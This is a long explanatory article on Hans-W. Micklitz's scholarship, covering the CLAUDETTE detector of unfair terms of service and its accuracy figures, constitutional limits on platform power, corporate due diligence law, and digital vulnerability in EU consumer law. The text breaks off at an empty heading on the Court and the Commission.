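# Hans-W. Micklitz on consumer law and constitutional limits in the algorithmic society

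## Micklitz's career, EU consumer law and the CLAUDETTE project

Hans-W. Micklitz is a German legal scholar who works on consumer law and European economic law. Since about 2017, much of his writing, most of it with co-authors, has been about whether European Union consumer law, which took shape around sales contracts in the 1970s and 1980s, can restrain companies that deal with people through algorithms. This work began with an experimental program that scans the terms of service of online platforms and marks clauses that may be unfair.

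Micklitz studied law and sociology in Mainz, Lausanne, Geneva, Giessen and Hamburg. He held a chair of private law and European economic law at the University of Bamberg, where he also headed an institute for European and consumer law. Academia Europaea's *Hans-Wolfgang Micklitz*, a 2017 biographical entry, lists standard contract terms and product safety among his main fields; his product-safety work included early studies of exports. In 2007 he moved to the European University Institute (EUI) in Florence, where he headed the law department from 2012 to 2014. A European Research Council grant funded his project on "European Regulatory Private Law" from 2011 to 2016. In those years he studied more broadly how private law, the rules on contracts and liability between private parties, had shifted from protecting free choice towards serving regulation and competition. He was also a distinguished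 professor at the University of Helsinki from 2015 to 2020.

He retired from his Florence chair in the summer of 2019, as the EUI's *Hans W. Micklitz Retires* (2019) records. He then became a part-time professor at the EUI's Robert Schuman Centre, according to the University of Rijeka's profile *Hans-W. Micklitz*. From 2019 to 2024 he was on a research team studying the regulation of computation, led by Giovanni Sartor, a legal theorist in Bologna and Florence who had already worked with him on the contract-reading program.

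### Two directives and the average consumer

This work relies mainly on two directives, which are EU laws that each member state writes into its national law. The Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 concerns the content of contracts. Under Article 3, a term is unfair if the two sides did not negotiate it individually and if, in breach of good faith, it tilts their rights and duties significantly against the consumer. Platform terms almost always meet the first condition, since users can only accept them or not use the platform. An annex gives a non-exhaustive list of terms that may be unfair, and the Court of Justice of the EU has interpreted the directive in several dozen judgments. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract normally remains in force.

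The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans traders from treating consumers in misleading, aggressive or otherwise unfair ways. The standard is normally the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Helberger, Micklitz and Twigg-Flesner (2025), in *Escher's Relativity*, describe this consumer as someone who, with some help from the law, can defend her own interests and "vote with her purse". The traditional exception was the vulnerable consumer, who needs extra protection because of age, infirmity or limited mental capacity.

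Consumers can hardly be expected to read terms of service that closely. By one estimate, reading privacy policies alone would take an internet user more than 200 hours a year, and a user who read everything still could not change any of it. The Unfair Contract Terms Directive applies whether or not consumers read the terms, and it provides two ways to challenge a term.

In individual control, a consumer is already in court and the judge examines the contract. *How to Protect Yourself From Unfair Contracts*, a guide by the Polish law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec, describes two Court of Justice rulings on the judge's role. *Océano* (2000) let national courts review terms on their own motion, and *Pannon* (2009) made that review a duty. But most consumers never sue, so there is also abstract control, in which a consumer organisation or public authority challenges a clause without waiting for a customer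 to bring a dispute. Member states differ in who may start proceedings and in whether a company risks a fine. In Poland, the consumer authority UOKiK charged Netflix on 25 August 2025 with using prohibited clauses. According to *Poland*, a law-firm note by Balcer-Kopka and Hughes, the clauses let the company change prices and other important terms without users' active consent.

Contract terms matter more on a platform than in a shop because the platform also uses them to govern its users, for example through a clause on closing accounts. Helberger and colleagues point out that platforms write the rules in their terms of use, monitor compliance, and then judge the cases themselves.

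### From hand-written rules to machine learning

Before an organisation can start abstract proceedings, someone has to find the contracts, search them for suspicious clauses, assess those clauses legally and draft the case. In *The Empire Strikes Back*, Micklitz, Pałka and Panagis (2017) argued that software could do part of this work, assisting lawyers without replacing them, and urged policy makers to support such tools. They distinguished this from state surveillance of individuals, since the software would monitor businesses in the interest of individuals.

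Their own program, named uTerms on the CLAUDETTE project page, was CLAUDETTE's predecessor. It used a dictionary and rules of the form "if the text contains this, then mark it". It found every clause that human readers had marked, but according to a footnote, other readers might have marked different clauses because the exercise calls for judgement.

CLAUDETTE, short for "clause detector", replaced the hand-written rules with machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from labelled examples. The EUI and BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation in Brussels, funded the project. The main study, *CLAUDETTE* (Lippi, Pałka and colleagues, 2018), followed a trial with 20 contracts and appeared in a journal in 2019. Micklitz was one of its seven authors, who were lawyers and computer scientists from Florence, Bologna and Modena.

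The team examined the terms of service of 50 platforms, including Facebook, Google, Netflix, Spotify and Uber. They chose platforms by number of users, global relevance and age, and used the latest version of the terms for European customers. They looked for eight types of clause. Five came from earlier legal research by Marco Loos and Joasia Luzak, and the team added arbitration, content removal and "contract by using", a clause that binds people merely because they use the service.

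Each relevant passage was graded as clearly fair, potentially unfair or clearly unfair. A grade of "clearly unfair" needed firm support, for example in the Directive's annex or in a judgment. A clause was "potentially unfair" if a lawyer could make a good argument against it that no court had yet settled.

| Type of clause | Clauses marked unfair or potentially unfair | Contracts containing them (of 50) | Condition for "clearly unfair" |
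|---|---|---|---|
| Limitation of liability | 296 | 49 | Covers physical injury, intentional damage or gross negligence |
| Unilateral termination | 236 | 48 | At any time, for any or no reason, or without notice |
| Unilateral change | 188 | 49 | Never; always "potentially unfair" |
| Content removal | 118 | 45 | At full discretion, or without notice or a chance to retrieve the content |
| Contract by using | 117 | 48 | Never; always "potentially unfair" |
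| Choice of law | 70 | 47 | Never; "potentially unfair" unless it is the law of the consumer's home |
| Jurisdiction | 68 | 40 | Sends the consumer to a court away from home |
| Arbitration | 44 | 28 | Held in another country, or decided at the arbiter's discretion |

Some sentences fall under several headings. In all, 1,032 of the 12,011 sentences contained a clause given one of the two unfair grades. The share ranged from 3.3% in Microsoft's terms to 16.2% in those of TrueCaller, a caller-identification app.

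For the main experiment, the team merged "potentially" and "clearly" unfair into a single class, so the detector could flag sentences a lawyer ought to look at but could not grade how unfair they were. The researchers removed fragments of fewer than five words, which left 9,414 sentences, 11% of them in the unfair class. They trained each system on 49 contracts, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until every contract had served as the test.

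Three numbers measure the program's success. Precision (P) is the share of flagged sentences that the experts had also marked. Recall (R) is the share of the experts' sentences that the program found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P+R), and is high only when both are high. A program that flagged everything would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.123 and an F1 of 0.217.

The best single system was a set of eight support vector machines, classifiers that learn a boundary between two groups of examples. Each machine looked for one type of clause, using single words, pairs of words and parts of speech, and the program flagged a sentence if any of the eight detected its clause type. Precision was 0.806, recall 0.779 and F1 0.784. An ensemble of five systems, in which three had to agree, did slightly better, at 0.828, 0.798 and 0.806. Two kinds of neural network had F1 scores of only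 0.722 and 0.698, which Lippi and colleagues attributed partly to the small amount of training data. Grammar helped less than vocabulary. Platform lawyers use many of the same phrases, and pairs such as "sole discretion", "any time" and "reserves the" helped identify the clauses.

An average contract in the test had about 188 sentences, of which the experts had marked 21. At the ensemble's error rates, a lawyer would get a list of about 20 sentences to check instead of all 188. The list would include 16 or 17 rightly flagged sentences and omit about four that the experts had marked. This makes the ensemble a useful filter for an organisation with a small staff, but a weaker basis for telling a consumer that a contract is safe.

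### One clause, step by step

The terms of Academia.edu, a site for sharing research papers, let the company end the service and the contract at its sole discretion, "at any time and without prior notice". The experts tagged this clause as unilateral termination and graded it clearly unfair because the company needs no reason and gives no warning. They graded a milder clause from the file-storage company Dropbox potentially unfair. Dropbox promised notice and listed its grounds for termination: a breach of the terms, a real risk of harm or loss, or twelve months without use of a free account.

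On the project's website, a user pastes in the text and the program highlights the suspect sentences. The Academia.edu sentence contains several of the telltale word pairs, and the program should highlight it and label it "unilateral termination". Dropbox's clause should get the same highlight and label, because the program does not separate the two grades. A lawyer still has to separate them and consider what the user could lose. Lippi and colleagues note that a right to end the contract may be fair in one setting but unfair in another, for instance where the user would lose purchased apps or an email address. If the lawyer thinks the case is good, an organisation can begin proceedings.

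Reading sentence by sentence can also miss how one passage qualifies another. Dropbox's terms sent all disputes to courts in San Francisco, but the next paragraph exempted consumers whose home law lets them sue locally, naming EU member states as an example. The experts marked the first passage clearly unfair and the second clearly fair, although together they leave EU consumers free to sue at home. The researchers acknowledged the problem and planned to account for context in later versions.

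A high score means agreement with the project's own experts. Lippi and colleagues say that only a ruling by a competent body, such as a court, can establish with certainty that a clause is unfair. At the time, for example, the Court of Justice had never ruled on "contract by using", so the experts based every label in that row of the table on legal argument.

### What a larger collection showed

Micklitz co-wrote further CLAUDETTE papers until 2021, on privacy policies, other markets and other languages. Colleagues continued the project, and Galassi, Lagioia and others (2024) extended the method beyond English in *Unfair clause detection in terms of service across multiple languages*.

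Lagioia, Jabłonowska and colleagues (2022) give the fullest picture of the market in *AI in Search of Unfairness in Consumer Contracts*, which Micklitz did not co-author. They doubled the collection to 100 contracts from nine market sectors. Of the 21,063 sentences in these contracts, 2,346 (11.1%) contained a potentially or clearly unfair clause. These figures do not depend on the software's accuracy, because they come from labels that experts assigned by hand and that were also used to train the program.

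The team sorted 629 clauses on liability into 18 practices. The most common was a vague, general exclusion, which made up 19.6% of all recorded instances. Exclusions for gross negligence (0.2%) and injury (1.1%), the two practices they regarded as clearly unfair, were rare. Most of the unfairness in these contracts is therefore in clauses that a detector can only flag, and a consumer organisation would have to argue that they are unfair.

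Every productivity and business tool in the sample disclaimed liability for lost data, including file storage and transfer services such as Dropbox and WeTransfer, compared with only about 7% of travel and accommodation services. Such exclusions also persisted over time. Airbnb's terms of June 2017 excluded liability for personal injury, which the Directive's annex lists as a suspect term, and Lagioia and colleagues found the same clause in the October 2020 version.

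### Newer language models on the same task

CLAUDETTE's labelled sentences have since become a common test for language models. In *Text to Trust*, Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues (2025) trained BERT, a small language model, on part of the data and reported an F1 of 0.892. They also tested five OpenAI models without training them on the labelled data, using a prompt that listed the kinds of clause to look for. These models found 89% to 92% of the unfair clauses but also flagged many fair ones. Their precision was between 0.29 and 0.43, and their F1 ranged from 0.44 for GPT-4o to 0.58 for o3-mini.

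BERT's lead over the OpenAI models is smaller than it looks. Juttu and colleagues describe one common test set, but BERT's reported accuracy fits a set in which about half the clauses are unfair, while the OpenAI models' results fit one with about 11%, the natural share. When fewer clauses are unfair, false alarms make up a larger share of those flagged. With the same error rates on a set with the natural share, BERT's precision would fall to about 0.5 and its F1 to roughly 0.64, not far above o3-mini. In the team's field trial, BERT flagged 188 of 937 clauses taken from the web, about a fifth, which is consistent with this lower precision, though nobody checked the results by hand.

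Neither approach scored higher than the 2018 ensemble's 0.806, but the comparison is rough because Lippi and colleagues tested on whole unseen contracts and averaged their scores differently. The OpenAI models tested are also old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models could do.

Wording is another weak point. *Efficient Prompt Optimisation for Legal Text Classification with Proxy Prompt Evaluator* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that small changes in the instruction can shift a language model's accuracy substantially. It also cites earlier work in which small changes to the phrasing of clauses disrupted classifiers for this task. A company might therefore avoid detection by rewording its terms without changing their substance. Even so, *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026), which matches platform terms to the categories of an EU database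 on content moderation, still cites CLAUDETTE as a model for sorting contract language into legal categories.

### Whether unfair terms persist

CLAUDETTE finds unfair clauses but does not remove them. It automates one of the four tasks that Micklitz, Pałka and Panagis described, and its makers still call the technology experimental. Some authorities have taken up the idea. Poland's consumer authority, for example, has used an AI tool to detect abusive clauses in the terms of online shops, according to the law firm CMS. But the European Commission's review of consumer law in digital markets, quoted by the law firm Freshfields, concluded that enforcement had "not rooted out" all unfair terms in those markets.

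The best evidence on persistence comes from Przemysław Pałka, Micklitz's co-author in 2017, and his colleagues. For *A dataset on the contents of 100 terms of service* (Pałka, Pałosz and colleagues, 2024), they went online from Poland on 22 February 2022 and downloaded the terms that 100 platforms apply to consumers there. Forty-four of the platforms belonged to companies headquartered in the United States, 38 to companies in the EU (15 of these in Poland) and 18 to companies elsewhere. Two researchers read every contract independently and scored it on 24 points, each from −1 (unfavourable to the consumer under EU law) to 1 (most favourable). American companies had the most unclear clauses and scored worse on class-action waivers, which stop consumers from suing as a group.

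Pałka, Porębski, Pałosz and Wiśniewska analysed these data in 2025 in *Do foreign service providers simply ignore the EU consumer law?* According to Helberger and colleagues' summary, the four researchers found that unfair terms remain prevalent and that companies headquartered outside the EU break the rules more often. They call for changes in how authorities and organisations enforce the Directive. A term that no court would uphold can still do harm, because a customer who reads it may decide not to complain. The team deliberately chose well-known platforms, so the results do not extend to every online service. The scores again reflect researchers' judgement, and the contracts date from early 2022.

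Newer evidence supports this. Euronews (2026) reported that researchers working on a Harvard archive of more than 20,000 legal documents from over 300 platforms found that the terms still limit users' ability to take companies to court. That finding describes what the terms contain, not whether they are lawful in the EU. The AI Accountability Lab's *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) gives a closer legal reading, based on hand annotation of the terms of six generative AI services. It concludes that a clause of the Chinese company DeepSeek requiring European consumers to bring their claims in China is unfair under the Directive. Clauses of this type were among the few that the CLAUDETTE team could mark as clearly unfair on the authority of the Court of Justice, which had decided *Océano* in 2000.

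## Constitutional Challenges in the Algorithmic Society and limits on private power

Consumer law lets courts strike down unfair contract terms, but it largely leaves in place a company's private power, meaning its ability to set and enforce rules for other people. The company can still write new terms and enforce the remaining ones. *Constitutional Challenges in the Algorithmic Society* (2021), which Micklitz edited with Oreste Pollicino, Amnon Reichman, Andrea Simoncini, Giovanni Sartor and Giovanni De Gregorio, examines how constitutional law should respond to that power. The book came out of an International Association of Constitutional Law research group, which held its first conference in Florence in 2019.

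In their introduction to *Constitutional Challenges in the Algorithmic Society*, Micklitz, Pollicino and colleagues point out that liberal constitutions treat the state as the only power able to restrict liberty, and only within its own territory. Companies that profile people by algorithm now affect the same liberties, often across borders and too fast for the usual court procedures. The editors see two possible responses, expanding constitutional law to cover platforms or reworking its relationship with private law, including the state's duty to regulate. They do not choose between these and describe their aim as a taxonomy of the problems.

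Micklitz and colleagues arranged the book into an opening chapter and three parts. Six chapters deal with fundamental rights, for example in predictive policing, five with regulation, and the last four with private actors. Micklitz wrote his own contribution, chapter 13 in the last part, with Aurélie Anne Villanueva.

### Constitutional rights against companies

The opening chapter, *Constitutional Law in the Algorithmic Society* (Pollicino and De Gregorio, 2021), explains digital constitutionalism, the view that constitutional values such as fundamental rights should also limit powerful technology companies. It describes how democracies at first left online companies largely alone and exempted intermediaries from liability, because the internet seemed to promise new opportunities. This freedom became power as platforms began to decide, increasingly by software, what people may say and find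 online. When Facebook and Google sent their human moderators home during the Covid-19 pandemic, accounts and posts disappeared for no specific reason. Users had no part in making the rules behind such decisions.

Pollicino, who wrote the pages on remedies, discusses two, the first of which is to let people invoke fundamental rights directly against a company ("horizontal effect"). In the United States the "state action" doctrine mostly prevents this, since the Bill of Rights binds only public bodies. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946) for a company that owned a whole town, but it read such exceptions narrowly in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). European courts have gone further. The Court of Justice applied the right to equal pay to private employers in 1976, and in four 2018 judgments it applied EU Charter rights, such as non-discrimination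 and paid leave, between private parties.

Those four judgments all concerned employers. The closest precedent for platforms is *Google Spain* (2014), in which the Court enforced privacy and data protection rights against a search engine. Pollicino argues that its aftermath shows horizontal effect is not enough. Google now assesses each request to remove a search result at its own discretion and with the help of algorithms, so people have a right but no fair procedure for enforcing it.

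His other remedy is therefore a set of new rights. Some concern the decision itself, such as a right to have a human make important decisions and a right to an explanation in plain language. Others are procedural, so that a platform would, for example, have to notify users and let them respond before closing their accounts, and keep records that a court or auditor could review. Pollicino saw a first example in the proposed Digital Services Act's rules on how platforms handle removals and complaints.

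It is less clear which companies these limits should bind. Pollicino quotes a US scholar who objects that influence over people's lives cannot be the criterion, because then every employer would count as a state. Pollicino and De Gregorio describe private power at length but give no test for when a company's freedom becomes private power.

### Two waves of corporate responsibility

In *Responsibilities of Companies in the Algorithmic Society*, Micklitz and Villanueva set aside the question of whether human rights bind companies directly and work "below the constitution". They examine the ordinary public and private law that already deals with companies' responsibilities across borders, from treaties and statutes to contracts and liability claims. Their idea of responsibility includes a moral side as well as legal liability.

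Their history follows the economist Richard Baldwin, who divides modern world trade into two stages. First the cost of transport fell, so companies could make goods in one country and sell them in another. Then the cost of communication fell, so companies could spread the production of a single good across many firms in many countries.

The first wave began in the 1960s and 1970s. Western states banned or restricted dangerous chemicals, medicines, pesticides and technical goods at home but let their companies keep exporting them, a policy that critics called "double standards". Consumer and environmental groups wanted the exporting states to end the practice. UN bodies sought a compromise that would require the receiving state's informed consent. The United States, then under Ronald Reagan, dominated the talks. The negotiations produced non-binding recommendations in the mid-1980s and, in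 1998, the Rotterdam Convention on hazardous chemicals and pesticides, which the United States signed but never ratified.

Micklitz had studied these exports at the time. Activists had raised the constitutional question of whether a state owes anything to the people abroad whom its companies endanger. He and Villanueva write that the Convention "suffocated the constitutional debate". Public argument gave way to ratification and then to paperwork at the European Chemicals Agency, while double standards continued.

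The other case from this period is Bhopal, the Indian city where a toxic gas leak at a US-owned chemical plant killed thousands of people in 1984. Victims sued the parent company, Union Carbide, in the United States, where damages were higher. The case raised most of the questions that remain difficult in this field, including whether the plant had to meet American, international or Indian safety standards, whether the parent was liable for its subsidiary, and which country's courts and laws should apply. In 1986 the US court declined to hear the case because it considered India the proper forum. The victims had to start again there and, according to Micklitz and Villanueva, never received adequate compensation.

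The second wave concerns platforms and global value chains, in which many firms linked by contract each contribute part of a product. By then, campaigners and courts were addressing companies directly and arguing in terms of rights, whereas those in the 1980s had mainly addressed states. The public focused on Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon, and often on a founder such as Mark Zuckerberg. In supply chains, lawmakers looked for a lead company that could be held responsible for all the firms above and below it.

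Micklitz and Villanueva doubt both habits because a value chain is usually a network of large, medium and small firms, and often no single firm controls it. Platforms are one part of this economy. They lower communication costs and have opened markets to small firms in the Global South. A law that holds one company responsible can work where that company controls its suppliers and can impose conditions on them by contract. Where no firm has such control, the law holds a company to promises it cannot keep. Looking only along the chain also misses the effects on outsiders, such as people who live near a factory. Micklitz and Villanueva want rules that treat the network as a whole and combine company law, contract, liability, labour, consumer and environmental law. They admit that nobody has yet worked out how to assign responsibility within a network.

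### The French vigilance law

Their main test case is France's 2017 duty of vigilance law. A large French company with subsidiaries abroad must draw up a plan that identifies serious risks to human rights, health, safety and the environment and sets out measures to prevent them. The plan must cover the businesses the company controls, as well as its subcontractors and suppliers. If the plan is missing or incomplete, anyone entitled to complain can send a formal notice, and the company then has three months to comply. The company can also be liable for harm that compliance would have prevented.

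A group of French NGOs reviewed 80 of these plans after the first year. Some companies had published nothing, while others had relabelled existing policies. Most plans dealt with risks to the company itself, although the law concerned risks to other people and the environment. Micklitz and Villanueva ask why suppliers further down the chain should behave better if the firm at the top does not take the duty seriously. Still, they think it is too early to condemn the approach. If most EU countries adopted similar duties, good practice might spread and firms might even compete over it.

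The courts offered little more certainty. In January 2020 a court in Nanterre heard the first case under the law, brought by French and Ugandan NGOs against the oil company Total, but ruled only that a commercial court should decide it. An older dispute shows how hard it is to hold a parent company liable without such a law. Gabonese employees of the firm COMILOG lost their jobs after a train accident and never received the compensation they were promised. A French appeal court ordered compensation, but in 2017 France's highest civil court annulled the ruling because the evidence of a link with the French parent was too weak.

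The chapter concludes that companies are responsible for what they do abroad, with support from legislation, political will and considerable corporate commitment. But it also concludes that nobody knows whether this works. That was a fair reading of the evidence in 2020, when one year of plans was available and a leading case was held up by a dispute over jurisdiction. It gives a legislator little to act on, although the chapter does favour duties that apply across all sectors and discusses with interest a European Parliament proposal for an independent authority to supervise them.

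### What has happened since

In 2024 the EU adopted the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary, it requires very large companies to check for human rights and environmental harm across their global "chain of activities". The EU began to cut the directive back before any company had to comply. A&O Shearman's *Omnibus I Directive Published In OJ* notes that a 2025 "stop-the-clock" directive postponed its application. A further directive, known as Omnibus I, entered into force on 18 March 2026.

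According to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*, the duties now broadly apply to EU companies with 5,000 employees and a turnover of €1.5 billion, and to foreign companies with that turnover inside the EU. The legislature also deleted the duty to adopt a climate transition plan. Van den Berghe, Riccardi and colleagues (2026) analyse this change for the environmental law group ClientEarth in *Corporate Environmental and Climate Due Diligence and Reporting in the EU*. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the remaining duties into national law, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026). For now, companies are mainly subject to national laws such as the French one.

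The amended directive is open to Micklitz and Villanueva's objection. It selects companies by size, so a chain of small and medium-sized firms falls outside it however much harm it does. Its history also supports their doubts about political will. In November 2020, a Swiss proposal won 50.73% of the popular vote but failed because it did not carry enough cantons. In their chapter, Micklitz and Villanueva partly attributed this failure to lobbying by multinationals. Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about Omnibus I in *By Invitation Only*, a report for the campaign group Transparency International EU. They examined legislators' meeting records and concluded that closed-door consultations had over-represented large companies and those linked to US interests.

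The chapter says very little about algorithms, although it appears in a book on the algorithmic society. It treats digital technology mainly as something that makes communication cheap. It does not discuss profiling, ranking or automated decisions, and the phrase "algorithmic society" returns only in the last sentence, as an open question. The next chapter in the book, *Consumer Law as a Tool to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (Gijrath, 2021), is much closer to Micklitz's other work. Gijrath asks what a consumer can do when an automated system refuses a transaction and no human is there to negotiate, and proposes rights to contest and trace the outcome.

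The network argument also fits platforms less well than supply chains. A clothing brand may not know who sewed a shirt, but a platform writes the terms for all its users, designs the software and closes accounts, so the responsible company is easy to find. Micklitz and Villanueva partly concede this on their last page, where they say that multinationals and technology giants may even own value chains, and that what happens there "stays there".

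### Constitutional limits outside the state

Societal constitutionalism, which the German legal sociologist Gunther Teubner developed in *Constitutional Fragments* (2012), would also have suited their material. It holds that constitutional limits can arise outside the state, within social sectors such as the economy. In Teubner's view, each sector tends to expand at the expense of the others, and no world state exists to stop it. A sector can develop higher rules about how it makes its own rules, and these can restrain it. It rarely does so voluntarily, so courts, unions, protest movements and public criticism have to pressure it. Corporate codes of conduct are one of Teubner's examples. Digital constitutionalism, by contrast, mostly relies on courts and legislatures to apply existing constitutional rights against companies.

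Micklitz and Villanueva write that a constitutional framing would require a discussion of global constitutionalism in the digital economy. They decline to debate whether a global constitution exists, citing Teubner's book in a footnote, and leave open whether private responsibility could ever have a constitutional basis. Micklitz had been bolder in 1995. In the subtitle of his German book on international product safety law, he promised the foundations of a "Rechtsverfassung", or legal constitution, for trade in hazardous products.

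Some of their views are nonetheless close to Teubner's. They treat contracts between firms as a way to regulate a value chain, and they want NGOs to influence companies from inside the network as well as through lawsuits. But they do not expect the economy to limit itself. Contracts mainly serve the company that dictates them, which may use its power for good or ill, and the French plans showed how little a company may do when left to design its own duties. They conclude that a return to the courts "seems inevitable". At least in this text, then, Micklitz is close to societal constitutionalism and sympathetic to it, but he still relies on legislation and judges.

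### Platforms as universal services

A more concrete proposal had appeared in March 2021 in *EU Consumer Protection 2.0*, a three-part report for BEUC by Helberger, Lynskey and colleagues (2021). Micklitz co-wrote the first part, on digital vulnerability. The proposal is in the third part, written only by Orla Lynskey and Peter Rott, who cite his work in support. They suggest treating certain platforms as services of general interest, the EU's term for services such as electricity, post and basic bank accounts. Providers of such services can have universal-service duties, which guarantee everyone access at a set quality and an affordable price.

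Lynskey and Rott first considered the constitutional route. German courts had already told Facebook to take free speech into account when it applied its terms, but this helps only people who already have an account. To get an account, a person would need a right that binds the platform directly, and would have to sue for it, possibly up to a constitutional court. Sectoral legislation can set the duties in advance for everyone. The proposal adapts four such duties from existing EU law.

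| Duty | Existing model | What it would mean for a platform |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Banks can close a basic account only on limited grounds | Accept all interested consumers; refuse or expel them only for overriding reasons, after a warning or suspension |
| Affordability | Broadband at an affordable price | Offer access without processing personal data; advertising based on context could still pay for the service |
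| Continuity | Post without interruption, except in emergencies | Let another provider take over if the service closes, possibly with state support |
| Protection of vulnerable customers | Limits on cutting off electricity | Meet the same obligations as telecoms companies, for example towards isolated elderly people |

Lynskey and Rott add duties meant to open the market. The most important is interoperability, which would let someone leave Facebook for a rival network and still exchange messages with friends who stayed.

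The duties would apply to services that have no real alternative and that people need for ordinary life, including social contact, politics, education, banking and finding work. For instance, a child whose school teaches through Google Classroom cannot choose another provider. The European Commission or a network of national regulators would decide which services are essential, and member states could add their own. Although the title refers to "powerful" platforms, the authors think the four duties in the table might apply to every provider of an essential service. They would reserve some of the market-opening duties for the largest companies, judged by criteria such as how much consumers and businesses depend on them.

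The main objection comes from the economist Wolfgang Kerber and the lawyer Heike Schweitzer, writing on interoperability in 2017. They argue that the reasons for universal service do not hold for digital platforms in general, and that a universal service policy should guarantee only a basic service. They add that forcing platforms to connect would interfere more than linking telephone networks does, because it affects how a company designs its product. Lynskey and Rott accept the point about design but answer that the present design also has serious consequences. They consider control over one's data and over what one sees part of the basic service. They also cite the UK competition authority's finding that people who use other social networks usually visit Facebook as well, while far fewer Facebook users visit the others.

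That reply is convincing for social networks, where people stay because their contacts are there. It is weaker for online shops, since customers can order elsewhere, and the limit to services without a real alternative is already a partial concession to the objection. Under the access duty, a platform could still exclude someone for repeatedly breaching a contract that the platform itself writes. A court would therefore have to review the terms for fairness before the right of access meant much.

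Lynskey and Rott thought the EU was unlikely to write any duty to respect fundamental rights into its platform laws. The Digital Services Act of 2022 went further than they expected by requiring online services to have due regard to users' fundamental rights when they enforce their terms. But neither that law nor the Digital Markets Act of the same year obliges a platform to accept every consumer who wants to join.

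## Digital asymmetry and digital vulnerability, from the 2021 BEUC report to the Digital Fairness Act

The first part of the same BEUC report deals with how platforms treat people once they have joined, which a right to join does not control. Micklitz wrote this part with Natali Helberger, a fellow lawyer, Marijn Sax, who works on ethics, and Joanna Strycharz, who works on persuasive communication. They studied whether the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive still works against companies that constantly learn from their customers' behaviour. In 2022 the four published their argument about vulnerability as a journal article, *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*.

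### Why anyone can be vulnerable

EU law's average consumer standard dates from *Gut Springenheide* (1998), a Court of Justice case about egg labels. The exception for vulnerable consumers in Article 5(3) of the Directive covers only a clearly identifiable group whose weakness the trader could reasonably have foreseen.

In the 2021 report, Helberger and colleagues object that people do not divide neatly into these two groups. Some weaknesses are part of being human, while others depend on the situation, such as a debt or a sleepless night, so how easily a person is persuaded can change within a day. A company may find a weakness that is already present, or it may trigger one.

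Online companies can search for such moments. They run A/B tests, showing different versions of a page to different users and comparing the results. From this data they can build a "persuasion profile", an estimate of how well each method of influence works on a particular person. One customer may respond to a countdown, and another to news of what friends have bought.

Helberger and colleagues trace the resulting imbalance to three features of digital markets. The first is automation, which lets a company run these experiments constantly and on everyone. The second is the ongoing relationship between company and user. The longer someone uses a fitness app or a chatbot, the more the company learns about her, while she learns little about the company. The third is architecture. The company builds the place where the consumer chooses, so it decides the default settings, the order of the options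 and the number of clicks needed to refuse. "Dark patterns" are designs that use this control to push people into choices they did not intend, for example by slipping an extra item into the shopping basket.

Helberger and colleagues call digital vulnerability, the consumer's side of this imbalance, a "universal state of defencelessness". Digital asymmetry describes the relationship as a whole, including the company's knowledge and its control over the design. They write that most if not all consumers are potentially vulnerable, which is a claim about exposure and does not mean that every user is harmed or is equally easy to exploit. They also accept that personalisation can help people find what they are looking for.

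Data protection law lets people refuse to let a company process their data, but research cited in the report suggests that this control may not solve the problem. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein found that when people had more control over sharing private information, they worried less about privacy and became more willing to publish sensitive details. Other studies found a similar false sense of security with privacy seals and with tools for opting out of targeted advertising.

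### Turning asymmetry into a legal test

The Directive's rule on misleading practices focuses on information, so it hardly applies to an offer that is accurate but exploits the user's state of mind. Helberger and colleagues therefore examine two other grounds.

The ban on aggressive practices covers "undue influence", which means exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision. A company that designs the whole environment and knows the user's weaknesses arguably has such a position. But a well-timed offer may feel welcome, which makes it hard to call "pressure".

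The general clause bans conduct that is contrary to professional diligence, the care people can reasonably expect from an honest trader, and is likely to materially distort consumers' economic behaviour. Exploiting digital asymmetry could count as a failure of diligence, and this ground fits better because it does not require pressure. But the clause does not mention asymmetry, so a court would have to read it in.

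By 2024 Micklitz and his co-authors wanted the legislature to settle the matter. They proposed changes in *Digital Fairness for Consumers*, a BEUC report by Helberger, Micklitz, Rott and five others, and in a companion article with Micklitz as first author. *Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026) summarises the plan; Sax and Helberger had worked on both earlier texts. The definition of a commercial practice would cover every design and interaction that consumers encounter online. A new standard of "digital professional diligence" would make it explicit that exploiting digital asymmetry or digital vulnerability is unfair. The Directive's blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances would also include manipulative and addictive designs.

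### The burden of proof

None of this helps much if nobody can prove what the software did. The person who alleges an unfair practice must normally prove it, but the evidence is on the company's servers, and people do not notice a design that manipulates them well. The Directive already lets courts and authorities require traders to back up their factual claims, but this power does not cover the timing of a message or the layout of a screen, because neither is a factual claim.

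Micklitz and his co-authors want to shift the burden to traders. In the 2024 version, someone must first point to a phenomenon that indicates an unfair practice. The trader must then give a meaningful explanation and disclose the relevant evidence. Albert and colleagues quote this passage, but their own list of demands is broader. It would require traders to show that their designs do not exploit asymmetry or vulnerability, and it does not mention any prior indication of unfairness. A company could therefore have to justify every screen it has designed.

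### Personalised prices

The second part of the 2021 report deals with personalised pricing, in which a trader uses data about a person to set that person's price. Supporters argue that it can be efficient, for instance when a trader offers a lower price to someone who would otherwise not buy. Helberger and colleagues answer that consumers reject the practice almost unanimously, including those who might gain from it. This is evidence of consumers' attitudes, but it does not show who would pay more. Their stronger argument is that a customer who does not know that others pay less cannot judge the offer, and the trader controls what each customer sees.

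EU law has dealt with this mainly through disclosure. Since 2022, traders have had to tell consumers when they personalise a price through automated decision-making, but they do not have to disclose what other people pay, so most of the asymmetry remains.

### The Court and the Commission respond

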